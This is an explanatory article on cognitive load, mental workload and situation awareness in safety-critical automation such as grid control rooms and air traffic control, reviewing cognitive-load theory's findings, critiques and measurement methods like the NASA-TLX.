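# Cognitive load and the design of automation for safety-critical work

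## What do cognitive load, workload and automation mean?

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory, the small, short-term store a person uses to hold and combine information while thinking. Mental workload, a related idea from human factors (the study of people working with machines), is the share of a person's mental capacity that a job takes up. Both matter wherever a person supervises a machine that does part of a dangerous job, as in airliners, power stations and the control rooms of electricity networks.

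A dispatcher in one of those control rooms might spend six hours of a night shift watching software balance supply and demand without her help, while the numbers on her screens barely change. Then a line fails. Alarms fill her displays, staff at two substations call at once, and she has a few minutes to work out which failure came first and which switch to open before the fault spreads.

The scene is invented, but its pattern comes from people who do the job. Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026), in *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, interviewed six dispatchers at a German energy supplier. The dispatchers described quiet periods when work was monotonous and their attention slackened, then network failures that brought several tasks and too much information at once and made them nervous and even angry. They said the sudden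 change from calm to pressure was among the most exhausting parts of the work. Interviews with six people at one company can't show how common this pattern is, but they give a fair idea of what it feels like.

### Working memory and schemas

In those few minutes the dispatcher has to remember the order of the alarms, what each caller said, and which lines are still carrying power. Working memory holds only a few items and loses them quickly. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items, and later estimates are nearer four. In 1959 Lloyd and Margaret Peterson showed that people who had just seen three consonants forgot most of them within about 18 seconds if counting backwards kept them from rehearsing.

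Long-term memory has no known limit of this kind, and its contents change what working memory can do. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) explains this with the word "characteristics". Someone learning to read English has to identify fifteen shapes, keep them in order and combine them, which may be more than working memory can manage. A practised reader takes them in as one familiar thing, without noticing any effort. The practised reader has a schema, an organised piece of long-term knowledge that working memory can treat as a single element.

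Sweller and colleagues claim that the limits of working memory apply to new information and effectively disappear when the material comes, already organised, from long-term memory. Their main support is Adriaan de Groot's study of chess players, published in 1946. They read it as showing that chess skill comes entirely from remembering board positions and the best moves for each. One can doubt that memory explains all of chess skill and still accept the more modest claim that knowledge combines many elements into a few.

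The modest claim already has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to measure how hard a task is. Nobody can read the difficulty off the task alone. Fifteen letters are fifteen elements for one person and one element for another, so Sweller and colleagues call measures of complexity that ignore the person's knowledge "largely useless". On this account, twenty alarms could be twenty separate facts to a trainee dispatcher and a single event, "we have lost that substation", to a veteran. (Cognitive-load theory also separates the load that comes from a task's own complexity from the load that comes from how someone has presented it.)

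### Mental workload is different from the amount of work

Human-factors researchers met a similar difficulty when they tried to work out how much a pilot or controller could safely handle. The obvious thing to count was the work itself, such as aircraft in the sector, alarms per minute or calls to answer. That quantity is the task load. Mental workload is the effect of the task load on a particular person at a particular moment.

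The international standard on the subject, which Rey-Becerra and colleagues follow, distinguishes "stress" from "strain", terms borrowed from mechanics. "Stress" is everything that acts on a person's mind from outside, and the term does not imply harm. "Strain" is the immediate effect on the individual, which depends on ability, experience and ways of coping, so two operators with identical desks and alarms can be under quite different strain.

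Air traffic control shows why the distinction matters. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council report on human factors in the job, describes Jean-Claude Sperandio's early finding that controllers spent less time on each aircraft when traffic rose unexpectedly. They may also drop peripheral tasks, space the aircraft further apart, or ask a colleague to take something over. Traffic can therefore rise for a while as workload stays roughly level, and errors may follow once controllers have no more adjustments to make. The analogy with mechanical stress fails here because a bridge cannot make such adjustments when a heavier lorry crosses it.

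How busy people look is not a sure sign of their cognitive load either. Observers at 47 radar sectors around Boston and New York rated how active the controllers seemed, and the ratings rose and fell with peak traffic. But a controller sitting still and working out whether two flight paths will cross may be under more load than one who is typing.

A simple calculation brings out another complication. Time-line analysis, one of the commonest ways of predicting workload, adds up the time that each task needs and divides the total by the time available:

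workload = total task time ÷ time available

Suppose that in one minute a controller must scan the radar display for 40 seconds and talk to a pilot for 30. Dividing the time required by the time available gives 70 ÷ 60, or about 117 per cent, which the method treats as overload. But controllers can easily talk to a pilot while they scan, as the National Research Council points out. They can't easily talk while listening to another controller, so if they had to spend the 40 seconds listening, they really would be overloaded. The American psychologist Christopher Wickens explains the difference by proposing that people have several pools of mental resources, and that tasks interfere most when they draw on the same one. Other theorists assume a single pool.

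Disagreements like that remain unresolved, which helps explain why the field has never settled on a definition of workload. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, collected 68 definitions. Several describe workload as the proportion of a person's total mental capacity in use at a given moment, which is the sense used here. This definition combines the person and the task in one quantity, but a proportion of capacity has no obvious value when a task demands more than the person has. Demand can also fall so low that attention and readiness to act suffer, a condition known as underload.

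### Situation awareness

Workload describes how hard someone's mind is working, not whether the person knows what is going on. Human-factors researchers call that knowledge situation awareness. Their definition, which follows the work of the engineer Mica Endsley, has three parts: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. For example, an air traffic controller might perceive that two aircraft are at the same height, understand that their courses converge and foresee that they will be too close in three minutes.

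Neither situation awareness nor workload measures the amount of work. A dispatcher with nothing to do at four in the morning may know exactly what state her network is in, or she may have lost track of it an hour earlier.

In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people controlled unmanned vehicles on an inspection task for a space station. On average, their awareness fell by roughly 20 per cent as workload rose, as one would expect if busy people have less attention to spare. However, the relationship varied between participants. The researchers measured workload by the participants' own ratings and by their performance on a second task. For half of the participants, awareness was correlated with only one of these measures, and for 30 per cent it was correlated with neither.

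Part of the explanation may be that staying aware takes effort. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* (1990) treats this effort as an integral part of a crew's workload, because a crew has to pay attention and draw inferences to keep up with the aircraft. If so, a low workload score could come from an operator who has everything under control, or from one who has stopped following the process and doesn't yet know there is a problem.

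### Stages and levels of automation

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system that performs on its own a function a human used to carry out. This definition covers systems as different as a thermostat and a self-landing aircraft, but it leaves out how much of the job the machine has taken over.

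In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed the scheme usually used to describe how much of a task is automated. It is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. It splits a task into four stages, modelled on how people process information: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A machine can take over any of these stages.

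Within each stage, the machine can have more or less authority. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a scale of authority for the deciding stage. Near the bottom, the machine offers a person a selection of options. Higher up, it picks one and carries it out unless the person vetoes it. At the top, it decides and acts without asking anyone.

Three familiar kinds of system fit into the scheme like this:

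| System | Gathering | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot holding a set altitude | Reads height and speed | Computes the deviation from the set altitude | Selects the correction | Moves the control surfaces |
| Alarm system in a plant | Samples the sensors | Compares each reading with a fixed limit | Left to the operator | Left to the operator |
| AI adviser for a dispatcher | Collects data from the network | Estimates the likely cause of a fault | Recommends a step, which the dispatcher may refuse | Left to the dispatcher |

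The autopilot has full authority at all four stages, but only over a narrow task, and the pilot still chose the altitude. If the table had described the task as "get the aircraft safely to Lisbon", the same autopilot would have filled much less of the row. A designer therefore has to define the task before using the scheme to classify a machine.

The alarm system has full authority over a modest amount of work, all of it at the early stages. An operator who hears the alarm still has to find the cause and choose a response. The adviser reaches the decision stage, where authority matters most, but has little authority there. Small design changes would alter its role. If its software only summarised the state of the network, it would stop at analysis. If it opened the switch itself unless the dispatcher objected within thirty seconds, it would have authority over both deciding and acting.

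"Degree of automation" combines stage and authority. One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it reaches a later stage, has more authority at the same stage, or both. By that rule the autopilot ranks above the adviser and the adviser above the alarm system, at least when each is measured against its own task. The ranking doesn't show how much more automated one system is than another, and some pairs can't be ranked at all. For example, a diagnostic system might hide alarms on its own authority, while an adviser shows every alarm and suggests a few possible actions. The diagnostic system has more authority at an early stage, but the adviser reaches a later one, and the scheme provides no way to weigh authority against stage.

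Parasuraman and colleagues built their scheme on the premise that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The dispatcher with an adviser has less diagnosing to do, but must now judge the adviser's diagnoses.

The scheme and the concepts around it have drawn criticism. In the early 2000s, Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, all researchers on safety and human error, argued that workload and situation awareness were folk concepts, everyday notions presented as science that no experiment could refute. They also mocked the stage-and-level approach as "abracadabra". Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure both concepts through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, and can distinguish both from performance. This answers the charge of untestability fairly well, but it does less to answer a different criticism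 from Jamieson and Skraaning. They agree with the engineer David Kaber that models based on the steps of human information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems do. They want the field to focus on the problems that designers of real plants face instead of constrained, artificial situations. The scheme is still a convenient vocabulary for describing what a machine does, but experiments are needed to determine whether it also predicts what happens to the person.

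### Two research traditions

The human-factors line of research goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators had to watch a screen for hours for faint, rare echoes. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem in the laboratory. *Cognitive tasks and combined statistical methods* credits Bornemann with introducing the concept of mental workload as a way to improve human-machine systems. Researchers began trying to assess workload in the 1950s and early 1960s, according to the National Research Council, and air traffic control was among the first areas they studied. Much of the theory dates from a 1977 NATO conference and the book that came out of it. Several thousand studies followed over the next two decades.

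The 1990 cockpit paper describes a shift in concern from crews having too much to do towards crews having to supervise automated functions. Research on situation awareness grew, while research on workload slowed somewhat. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) review the history of the field in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*. The themes they identify include control theory, levels of automation, and adaptive automation, in which machines change their share of the work to suit the situation or the operator's state.

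Cognitive-load theory started in education, when John Sweller, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, was studying how students solve problems. He and Marvin Levine published the first relevant experiments in 1982, and Sweller first described the theory in full in 1988. For a decade, only a small group of researchers in Australia and at the University of Twente in the Netherlands worked on it. A joint article in 1998 brought it to a much wider audience and had more than 5,000 citations by 2019. The aim throughout was better teaching, judged by whether students learned more.

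Both traditions assume that the mind has limited capacity, but they developed largely separately. Instructional psychologists study what students will have learned later, while human-factors researchers study whether controllers can cope with the task at hand. There has been some exchange between the fields. *A multidisciplinary approach of workload assessment in real-job situations*, a 2014 review, discusses cognitive-load theory alongside models of strain at work, and Longo and colleagues include the theory in their survey as one of 22 that bear on workload. Some researchers now treat the two central terms as synonyms. *Modeling Cognitive Load as a Self-Supervised Brain Rate* does so on the ground that nobody has formally established a difference. That gap is a reason to merge the terms, but it is equally a reason to be cautious about doing so.

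The term "degree of automation" can mislead because cognitive load researchers and engineers use it differently. In the abstract of their 1998 article, Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas use it to describe how far practice has made a schema, or piece of knowledge, effortless to use. A practiced reader, for example, no longer notices letters. An engineer designing a control room uses the same phrase to describe how much of the dispatcher's job the software does.

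## What has cognitive-load theory found about learning?

Cognitive-load theory grew out of an experiment in which students solved problems and learned almost nothing from them. In 1982 John Sweller and his colleagues asked university students to turn a starting number into a target number using only two operations, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69, as often as they liked and in any order. A computer did the arithmetic. To get from 31 to 3, for example, a student could go through 93, 24 and 72. Alternating the two operations, starting with multiplication, solved every problem. Most students reached their targets without much trouble, even when they needed ten moves.

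Very few of the students noticed the rule. In *The Development of Cognitive Load Theory*, Sweller (2023) recalls being "astonished" that people could follow a rule repeatedly without seeing it. Those who noticed it solved long problems easily, but they also tried to alternate on a problem that needed only two multiplications in a row. Telling the students the rule would have taken a few seconds, and Sweller began to wonder why teachers ask beginners to discover such things by solving problems.

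He attributed this to the limits of working memory. People who don't know a method usually use means-ends analysis, in which they compare where they are with where they want to be and look for a move that narrows the gap. This works, but they have to keep the present number, the target and the possible moves in mind at once, which leaves little capacity for noticing a pattern in their earlier moves.

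If this is right, removing the target should help people learn. Suppose a car accelerates steadily from rest for a minute and reaches 2 kilometres per minute. A student asked to find the distance travelled will work backwards from the distance. If she is instead asked to calculate "as many variables as you can", she has no target to work backwards from, so she takes whatever step the known values allow. Sweller and Levine reported the benefit of such goal-free problems, which is the oldest of the theory's effects.

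### Intrinsic, extraneous and germane load

Cognitive-load theorists classify load by its origin. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material, given what the learner already knows. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented or from the procedure the learner must follow, such as a means-ends search. A teacher can cut extraneous load by redesigning the lesson. Sweller and colleagues hold that intrinsic load changes only if the learner becomes more expert or has something different to learn.

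In 1998 they added a third type, germane load, to the total. This was the load of learning itself, through building schemas. A good lesson would cut extraneous load so that students could use the freed capacity for germane load.

Counting germane load as part of the total created an arithmetic problem. A lesson might have 4 units of intrinsic load and 3 of extraneous load, 7 in all, though nobody can measure load in such units. If a teacher's redesign cuts extraneous load to 1 and germane load takes up the 2 freed units, the total is still 7, and students should find the new lesson as demanding as the old one. But in numerous studies, load fell when researchers reduced the extraneous part. Sweller and colleagues therefore redefined germane load as the working-memory resources that a learner devotes to intrinsic load, so it no longer adds to the total.

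Slava Kalyuga, who has often worked with Sweller, argued in 2011 for only two types of cognitive load, intrinsic and extraneous. He thought germane load, as theorists had traditionally described it, was essentially the same as intrinsic load. No one had needed it to explain an experimental result. Sweller now agrees that no data had called for germane load, and writes that he and his colleagues introduced it because it seemed plausible and interesting.

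De Jong (2009) had made a more damaging complaint in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*. He argued that with a good kind of load (germane), a bad kind (extraneous) and a neutral kind (intrinsic), a theorist can explain any result afterwards. When students report more load, the extra load can be called germane if they learned more and extraneous if they learned less. In his example, students who practised on varied problems reported higher load and did better on unfamiliar problems, and Sweller and his co-authors concluded that the extra load must have been germane. But in another study, in which people learned to find faults in a distillery, varied practice improved performance on new problems without raising reported load.

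Dropping germane load from the total only partly answers this objection. Sweller and colleagues now attribute the benefit of varied practice to a change in intrinsic load, which could look like the same explanation under a new name. The theory would be much easier to test if researchers could work out a task's load before anyone attempted it.

Some evidence also counts against the two-part scheme. When Krieglstein and Beege (2022) pooled research on load questionnaires, the results seemed to support three factors, including germane load. But people may answer questions about how hard they concentrated differently from questions about how difficult the material was, even if germane load isn't a separate demand on working memory.

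### Counting the elements in a problem

Cognitive-load theory uses element interactivity to estimate load in advance. Element interactivity is the number of items a person must hold in mind together because each depends on the others. Chemical symbols hardly interact, since a student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about chlorine. Learning the whole periodic table is therefore difficult, but it never puts much into working memory at once. An equation has fewer parts, but a change to one side requires a change to the other, so the student must hold both sides in mind together.

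Take the problem a/b = c, where the student has to find a. Cognitive-load researchers count 28 elements for a novice:

| What the novice has to take in | Elements | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The problem as set | 6 | 6 |
| Multiplying the left side by b will remove the denominator, and gives ab/b | 4 | 10 |
| To keep the equation equal, the right side needs multiplying by b too | 3 | 13 |
| The new equation, ab/b = cb | 7 | 20 |
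| The b above the line cancels the b below it, which leaves a alone | 7 | 27 |
| a = cb is the answer | 1 | 28 |

For someone who knows this kind of problem well, the count is 1, because she recognises the equation and recalls the solution with it, much as a practised reader recognises a word.

Working memory can't hold close to 28 items. According to this account, a novice must still combine them all at some point to understand the solution, and she does this by going through the steps repeatedly or writing some of them down.

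The count of 28 for a/b = c is less exact than it looks. The same researchers give 3x = 9 a count of 15 by adding up the written symbols in three lines of working, and that rule would give a/b = c a count of 16. Researchers also can't inspect a student's long-term memory to see what has become a single element for her. Sweller accepts that the counts are estimates. Experiments can still be sound, because researchers usually compare tasks whose counts are so far apart that a miscount of ten wouldn't matter, but the counts give little help to a teacher choosing between two fairly similar lessons.

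De Jong doubts that elements alone explain how difficult a task is. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where players move disks between pegs, children found it considerably harder to finish with a disk on every peg than with all the disks on one, although both versions took the same number of moves.

### Worked examples

A worked example is a problem with its full solution written out. In 1985 Sweller and Graham Cooper gave some students worked examples in algebra, each followed by a similar problem to solve, while others had to solve all the problems themselves. In several experiments, the students who had studied the examples scored higher on a test afterwards.

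Both groups face the same algebra, and the example doesn't remove any of the 28 elements. But it lets the student look at a few of them at a time, because she doesn't have to choose the next move or judge whether the last one helped. A student working alone has to do both. She may also try an approach that leads nowhere, and she can't know which of her steps were useful until she reaches the answer.

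The evidence for this effect in mathematics is good. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* combined 55 studies, from elementary school to university level, and found an average benefit of g = 0.48, where g is the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with worked examples would score higher than about 68 per cent of the comparison students.

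A related method is the completion problem, in which students get part of the solution and supply the rest. Teachers can use it as a stage between showing the full solution and showing none of it.

### Split attention, redundancy and speech

When Sweller's team moved from algebra to geometry and physics, the worked-example effect disappeared. The failures went on for several years, and Sweller writes that they seemed to signal an early end for the theory.

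The team eventually blamed the layout. In an algebra example, each line follows from the one above, so a student can read straight down. A geometry example usually has a diagram with a list of statements beneath it, and neither makes sense alone. Suppose a student is learning to find angle DBE. The first step works out angle ABC from the other two angles of a triangle, and the second notes that DBE is equal to ABC. If the steps are printed below the diagram, she reads "ABC", searches the diagram for it, then returns to the text and does the same for "BAC". Researchers count about 8 elements in this version, most of them due to the searching. They count 2 if the designer prints each step on the diagram beside its angle.

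Students in geometry and physics again learned more from worked examples than from solving problems once the text was moved into the diagrams. The harm from making learners combine separated sources is now called the split-attention effect, and Rohani Tarmizi and Sweller first published on it in 1988.

The benefit of integrating text with diagrams also failed to replicate when Paul Chandler and Sweller used a diagram of blood flowing through the heart, lungs and body, with sentences describing the same flow. Moving the sentences into the diagram gave no advantage, but deleting them did. The arrows already showed the route, so readers spent effort on text that added nothing. Sweller calls this the redundancy effect. Designers therefore need to ask whether a reader could understand one source without the other before combining them.

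Schroeder and Cenkci (2020) report in *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle* that two meta-analyses support reducing split attention by placing related words and pictures close together, but it isn't clear why this works. One possible explanation is lower extraneous load. Another is that readers spend less time searching and have more time to study, which alone might improve their scores.

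Replacing written text with speech can also relieve the eyes. In the modality effect, students learn more from a diagram with spoken commentary than from the same diagram with written text, supposedly because people process sights and sounds partly separately. Some researchers found the reverse, as did Wayne Leahy and Sweller in the first of two experiments in 2011. They suspected that the commentary was too long. Speech disappears once spoken, so listeners must remember the beginning of a long explanation while they take in the end. Leahy and Sweller shortened the text in the second experiment, and students learned more from speech. They called the harm from long speech the transient information effect.

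De Jong, however, noted that in most of the experiments that found an advantage for speech, a computer set a fast pace, and that the advantage often disappeared when students could stop and go back. In one study of self-paced biology lessons, the advantage appeared only among students who chose to go quickly.

The psychologist Richard Mayer, who did much of the research on speech and diagrams, replied in *Seeking a science of instruction* (2009) that such limits on the benefit of spoken commentary confirm the theory. If commentary helps by relieving an overloaded working memory, it should help less when students have time to reread. This is a fair reply, but it gives teachers who let their students set the pace less reason to record a commentary.

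### Expertise reversal

All these methods were designed for novices. Their benefits tend to shrink with more knowledgeable learners, and in some cases the method that helped novices more becomes less effective than the alternative. This is called the expertise-reversal effect. The usual explanation, similar to the one for redundancy, is that an advanced student already has the solution in long-term memory as a single element, so a step-by-step account is extra material to process.

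*Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments from 2015 in which novices either learned geometry formulae, which involved few interacting elements, or learned to use the formulae to solve problems, which involved many. Some students produced answers, while others studied answers provided by the researchers. Novices did better on the formulae when they produced the answers, but better on the problems when they studied worked examples. When the researchers repeated the comparison with more expert students, for whom both tasks were simple, producing answers was the better method.

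*Self-explanation in the domain of statistics* compared four teaching methods. Students who knew little gained the most conceptual understanding from worked examples, while those who knew more gained the most from formulating their own arguments.

The best evidence so far comes from a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which covers 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers from Learning & the Brain, reports that students with little prior knowledge scored 0.505 standard deviations higher with more support than with less, while those with a lot of prior knowledge scored 0.428 lower. On these figures, giving more support to a class split evenly between the two groups would raise its average by only about 0.04 standard deviations, because the losses would almost cancel the gains.

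The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and there were few studies in primary schools. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that "expertise" here means knowledge of a narrow task. The "experts" may be students a few lessons ahead of their classmates, so a result about them doesn't automatically extend to someone with twenty years in a profession.

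### Desirable difficulties

Another line of research seems to recommend the opposite of worked examples. In 1994 the psychologist Robert Bjork argued that some difficulties slow students down during a lesson but help them remember and apply the material later. He called these desirable difficulties. One is retrieval practice, in which students take a test on material instead of rereading it. Another is generating an answer instead of reading one.

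Two meta-analyses put the benefit of testing at 0.50 and 0.56 standard deviations, and a third, covering 86 studies, put the benefit of generating answers at 0.40. Worked examples have a benefit of about the same size. This is awkward because a worked example gives students an answer they haven't had to generate.

Chen and colleagues try to reconcile the two findings through element interactivity. Recalling one foreign word takes little working memory, so a learner can handle some extra difficulty and may benefit from it. Someone still struggling to understand a complicated procedure has no capacity to spare and would do better to study it again.

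Several experiments fit this account. Leahy and others taught primary-school children to read a bus timetable, a complicated task at that age. In two experiments, children who studied one worked example after another did better than children who studied an example and then solved a problem. A third experiment, with a test a week later, found no benefit from solving problems. Tamara van Gog and Liesbeth Kester had students find faults in electrical circuits. Students who only studied examples did as well on an immediate test as those who also solved problems, and better on a delayed one. The delayed result is more surprising, because supporters of desirable difficulties expect them to help later.

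Fred Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer had tested a similar prediction in 1994. They expected varied practice problems to help students who studied worked examples, because these students had mental capacity to spare, but not students who solved the problems themselves. The results confirmed this.

But other results are harder to reconcile. In a medical-education trial, some trainees finished with a test while others spent the same time on more practice, and two weeks later the tested trainees had better skills. Medical skills seem more complex than a list of foreign words. The trainees may have known enough by then for the skills to be simple for them, but that is hard to check without a good measure of what they knew.

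The two sides also use the word "test" differently. Chen and colleagues count any problem solving as a test, even when novices have to work out a method they have barely learned. In much of the research on retrieval practice, students recall something they have already read. Failing to invent a method may have little in common with struggling to recall a paragraph.

*Revisiting cognitive load theory* (2020) rejects the reconciliation. It cites clear evidence for retrieval practice and for productive failure, in which students attempt a problem before being taught how to solve it. Cognitive-load theorists recommend the reverse order, from worked examples through completion problems to independent work. The article concludes that these conflicts should make teachers question the theory's usefulness in medicine and other complex fields. That conclusion seems too strong given the bus-timetable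 and circuit experiments, but it is a reasonable objection to any general rule that examples must come first.

### Measuring cognitive load

These disputes would be easier to settle if researchers could measure load directly. Instead, they usually ask a single question, which Paas introduced in 1992 when he had students rate their mental effort on a nine-point scale from "very, very low" to "very, very high".

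De Jong found that researchers had since used scales with five, seven, nine, ten and a hundred points. Some researchers asked about effort and others about difficulty, and the two questions can give opposite results. Most asked only once, at the end of the lesson, although load may rise and fall throughout. The ratings are also hard to compare between studies. In one experiment, students in the most successful group rated their load at about 3 out of 7, while in another, the least successful group rated theirs at 2.5.

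He also pointed out that a rating can't show overload. The theory's central claim is that learning suffers when a task demands more than working memory can provide, but nobody knows which number on the scale marks that point. A researcher can show that one group reported less load than another without knowing whether both were overloaded or neither was.

Researchers can also measure load by giving students a second task, such as pressing a key whenever the screen changes colour, and treating slow reactions as a sign that the lesson is taking up their capacity. This method tracks load as it happens, but education researchers had rarely used it when de Jong wrote.

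More recent evidence on self-ratings is mixed. Krieglstein and Beege found some support for questionnaires that ask about each type of load separately. But *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (2024), a meta-analysis, found only an indirect link between perceived effort and results. Students who felt they were working harder were less confident that they had learned, and less confident students tended to score lower. A high effort rating may therefore partly reflect a student's suspicion that the lesson is going badly.

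Many of the classic experiments didn't measure cognitive load, as Sweller and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers used the theory to design a lesson, and if students learned more from it, they counted this in the theory's favour. The lessons can still be better, but the results are only indirect evidence that working memory is the reason.

### Can anyone prove the theory wrong?

De Jong concluded that the theory was hard or even impossible to falsify. Sweller's 2023 article can be read as a long answer to that charge. He distinguishes direct replication, in which researchers repeat an experiment as closely as they can, from conceptual replication, in which they test the same idea with different materials. Failures of the first kind usually point to a problem with the experiment. Failures of the second kind may mean that the theory lacks detail, and he argues that his own theory grew by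 supplying it:

| What failed to replicate | What the researchers added |
|---|---|
| Worked examples outside algebra | The split-attention effect |
| Split attention, when each source made sense alone | The redundancy effect |
| The modality effect, with long speech | The transient information effect |
| Many effects, when few elements interacted | The expertise-reversal effect |

Some of the exceptions in the table led to new predictions that could have turned out wrong, which distinguishes them from excuses that could save any theory from failure. Leahy and Sweller tested their explanation for the failed modality effect by shortening the speech, and the 2015 geometry experiments could easily have come out differently. The exceptions are weakest where they rely on element counts, because researchers who get an unexpected result can always decide that the task was simpler, or the students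 more expert, than they had thought. Publishing the counts before running the experiment would remove much of that freedom.

Most research on cognitive-load theory is experimental. In *How Scientific Is Cognitive Load Theory Research*, Martella, Lawson and Robinson (2024) compared it with the rest of educational psychology, where most studies are observational. In a passage that the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, they report that all but two of the cognitive-load articles used experimental or intervention designs. These designs make it easier to tell whether a teaching method caused an improvement, but they don't by themselves show that the method worked by reducing load.

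De Jong also objected that the experiments don't look much like education. In the studies he lists, students watched a slideshow for two and a half minutes or a multimedia lesson for six, often on a subject they had no reason to care about, and they could rarely take notes. Mayer replied that laboratory and classroom studies have different strengths, and that some of Sweller's experiments involved trainees in industry. Mayer's points are fair, but an effect from a six-minute lesson could still fade over a term in which students can reread the textbook and ask questions.

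Researchers have also applied the theory outside the classroom. *Overloaded minds and machines* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a cognitive-load framework to people working with AI. De Jong's criticism doesn't rule out all such uses. He thinks ordinary students can usually avoid overload by slowing down or using a notepad, but that people learning complex, time-critical tasks, such as flying a fighter plane, often can't.

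## Does a theory of learning apply to people operating machines?

Pilots and control-room operators often can't slow down or make notes, so the limits of working memory should matter a great deal to them. But advice that helps students learn may not help a dispatcher cope during a shift.

Sweller's number puzzle, for example, failed as a lesson, but the students reached the targets and would have done well if that had been their job. Desirable difficulties, by contrast, may help a student learn, but designers would not want to build one into the display that a dispatcher uses during a blackout.

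The two fields also study different people. Most cognitive-load experiments involve novices, while many human-factors researchers are interested in experienced professionals, whose schemas should make the same task much less demanding. *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room With Plant Technology* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) reports workload ratings from 30 experienced operators and 71 students who carried out emergency tasks in a simulated nuclear control room. On a scale from 0 to 100, the operators averaged 28 and the students 31. The comparison isn't clean, because the operators used conventional panels and the students used touchscreens. Everyone also followed a written procedure, which may have given the operators little chance to use what they knew. Still, the gap is probably smaller than one would expect if load depended heavily on expertise.

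Students and operators also work on different timescales. A lesson may last a few minutes, with a test a week later. An operator's shift lasts for hours, but she may have very little time to respond when something goes wrong. In September 2016, all of South Australia lost power 90 seconds after bad weather damaged a line.

Cognitive-load theorists mostly attribute failure to overload. The National Research Council asks researchers to consider the entire range of workload, since air traffic controllers have also made errors when traffic was light or moderately complex. It cites the air traffic researcher David Hopkin, who suggested in 1995 that the large amount of research on overload had led people to neglect underload.

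### Effort ratings and the NASA-TLX

Results from one field are useful in the other only if both measure roughly the same thing. *Measurement of Cognitive Load in Instructional Research* (Paas and Adam, 1994) distinguishes mental load, which comes from the task, from mental effort, which is the capacity a person gives to it. People rate their effort on the nine-point Paas scale, so a rating of 2 could come from someone who finds the task easy or from someone who has stopped trying. A teacher can usually tell which from the student's test results, but an operator may work for weeks before anything happens that would show the difference.

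Human-factors researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, instead. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* derives it from people's ratings of ten possible sources of workload in 16 experiments, ranging from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulations. The final questionnaire has six scales, each from 0 to 100. On the performance scale, 0 means good and 100 means poor, so that a high number on any scale adds to the workload score.

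The person also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times she picks a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight. A dispatcher who has just dealt with a line failure might answer like this:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 85 | 5 | 425 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
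| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| Total | 340 | 15 | 1,090 |

Her score is 1,090 ÷ 15, or about 73.

Many researchers leave out the pairs and take a plain average of the six ratings. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) explains that they do this to save time, and that weighted and unweighted scores have correlated highly in some studies. But highly correlated scores can still differ. The dispatcher's plain average is 340 ÷ 6, or about 57, 16 points lower than her weighted score, mostly because physical demand now counts as much as mental demand. Someone who compares a weighted score from one control room with a plain average from another could easily mistake the difference in arithmetic for a difference in workload.

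A single score can also hide high demands of a particular kind. The nuclear operators' 28 was a plain average, and they rated mental demand alone at 45. On the Multiple Resource Questionnaire, which measures how much a task uses particular mental processes, they gave 77 to one kind of spatial attention and 71 to short-term memory. Lin and colleagues conclude that the NASA-TLX had not fully captured the demands of the task. That may be right, but the two questionnaires measure different things. People use spatial attention constantly when they walk through a crowd, and few would call it hard work.

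### Heartbeats, eye movements and second tasks

Bodily measures don't rely on self-report, but they can miss differences in effort that people do report. The interval between heartbeats varies slightly, and one component of this variation, linked to blood pressure control, tends to shrink when people concentrate. Paas and Adam compared this component with effort ratings from students learning geometry for programming machine tools. The average rating rose from 3.8 on the practice problems to 5.7 on harder test problems. The heart measure was 3,408 at rest, 2,358 during practice and 2,292 during the test, and the difference between practice and test was not reliable.

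The heart measure wasn't very consistent either. Paas and Adam compared it across four rest periods and found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.45. The ratings were much more consistent, with reliabilities of 0.90 in one experiment and 0.82 in another, where 1 would be perfect. However, a person can be consistently wrong about how hard she is working, and Paas and Adam accept that their data couldn't show whether the ratings were valid.

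In *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022) studied Australian energy market operators, using variation in heartbeat as their main measure. They found higher load during unexpected events than during normal operation. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a calm shift and an emergency differ much more than two sets of geometry problems do. But an emergency also alarms people, which affects the heart, so the change may not be due to thinking alone.

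The operators also wore glasses that tracked their gaze. Researchers have linked rapid eye movements with high load, but a designer would want to know whether an operator's eyes moved a lot because the problem was complicated or because related information was on screens that were far apart.

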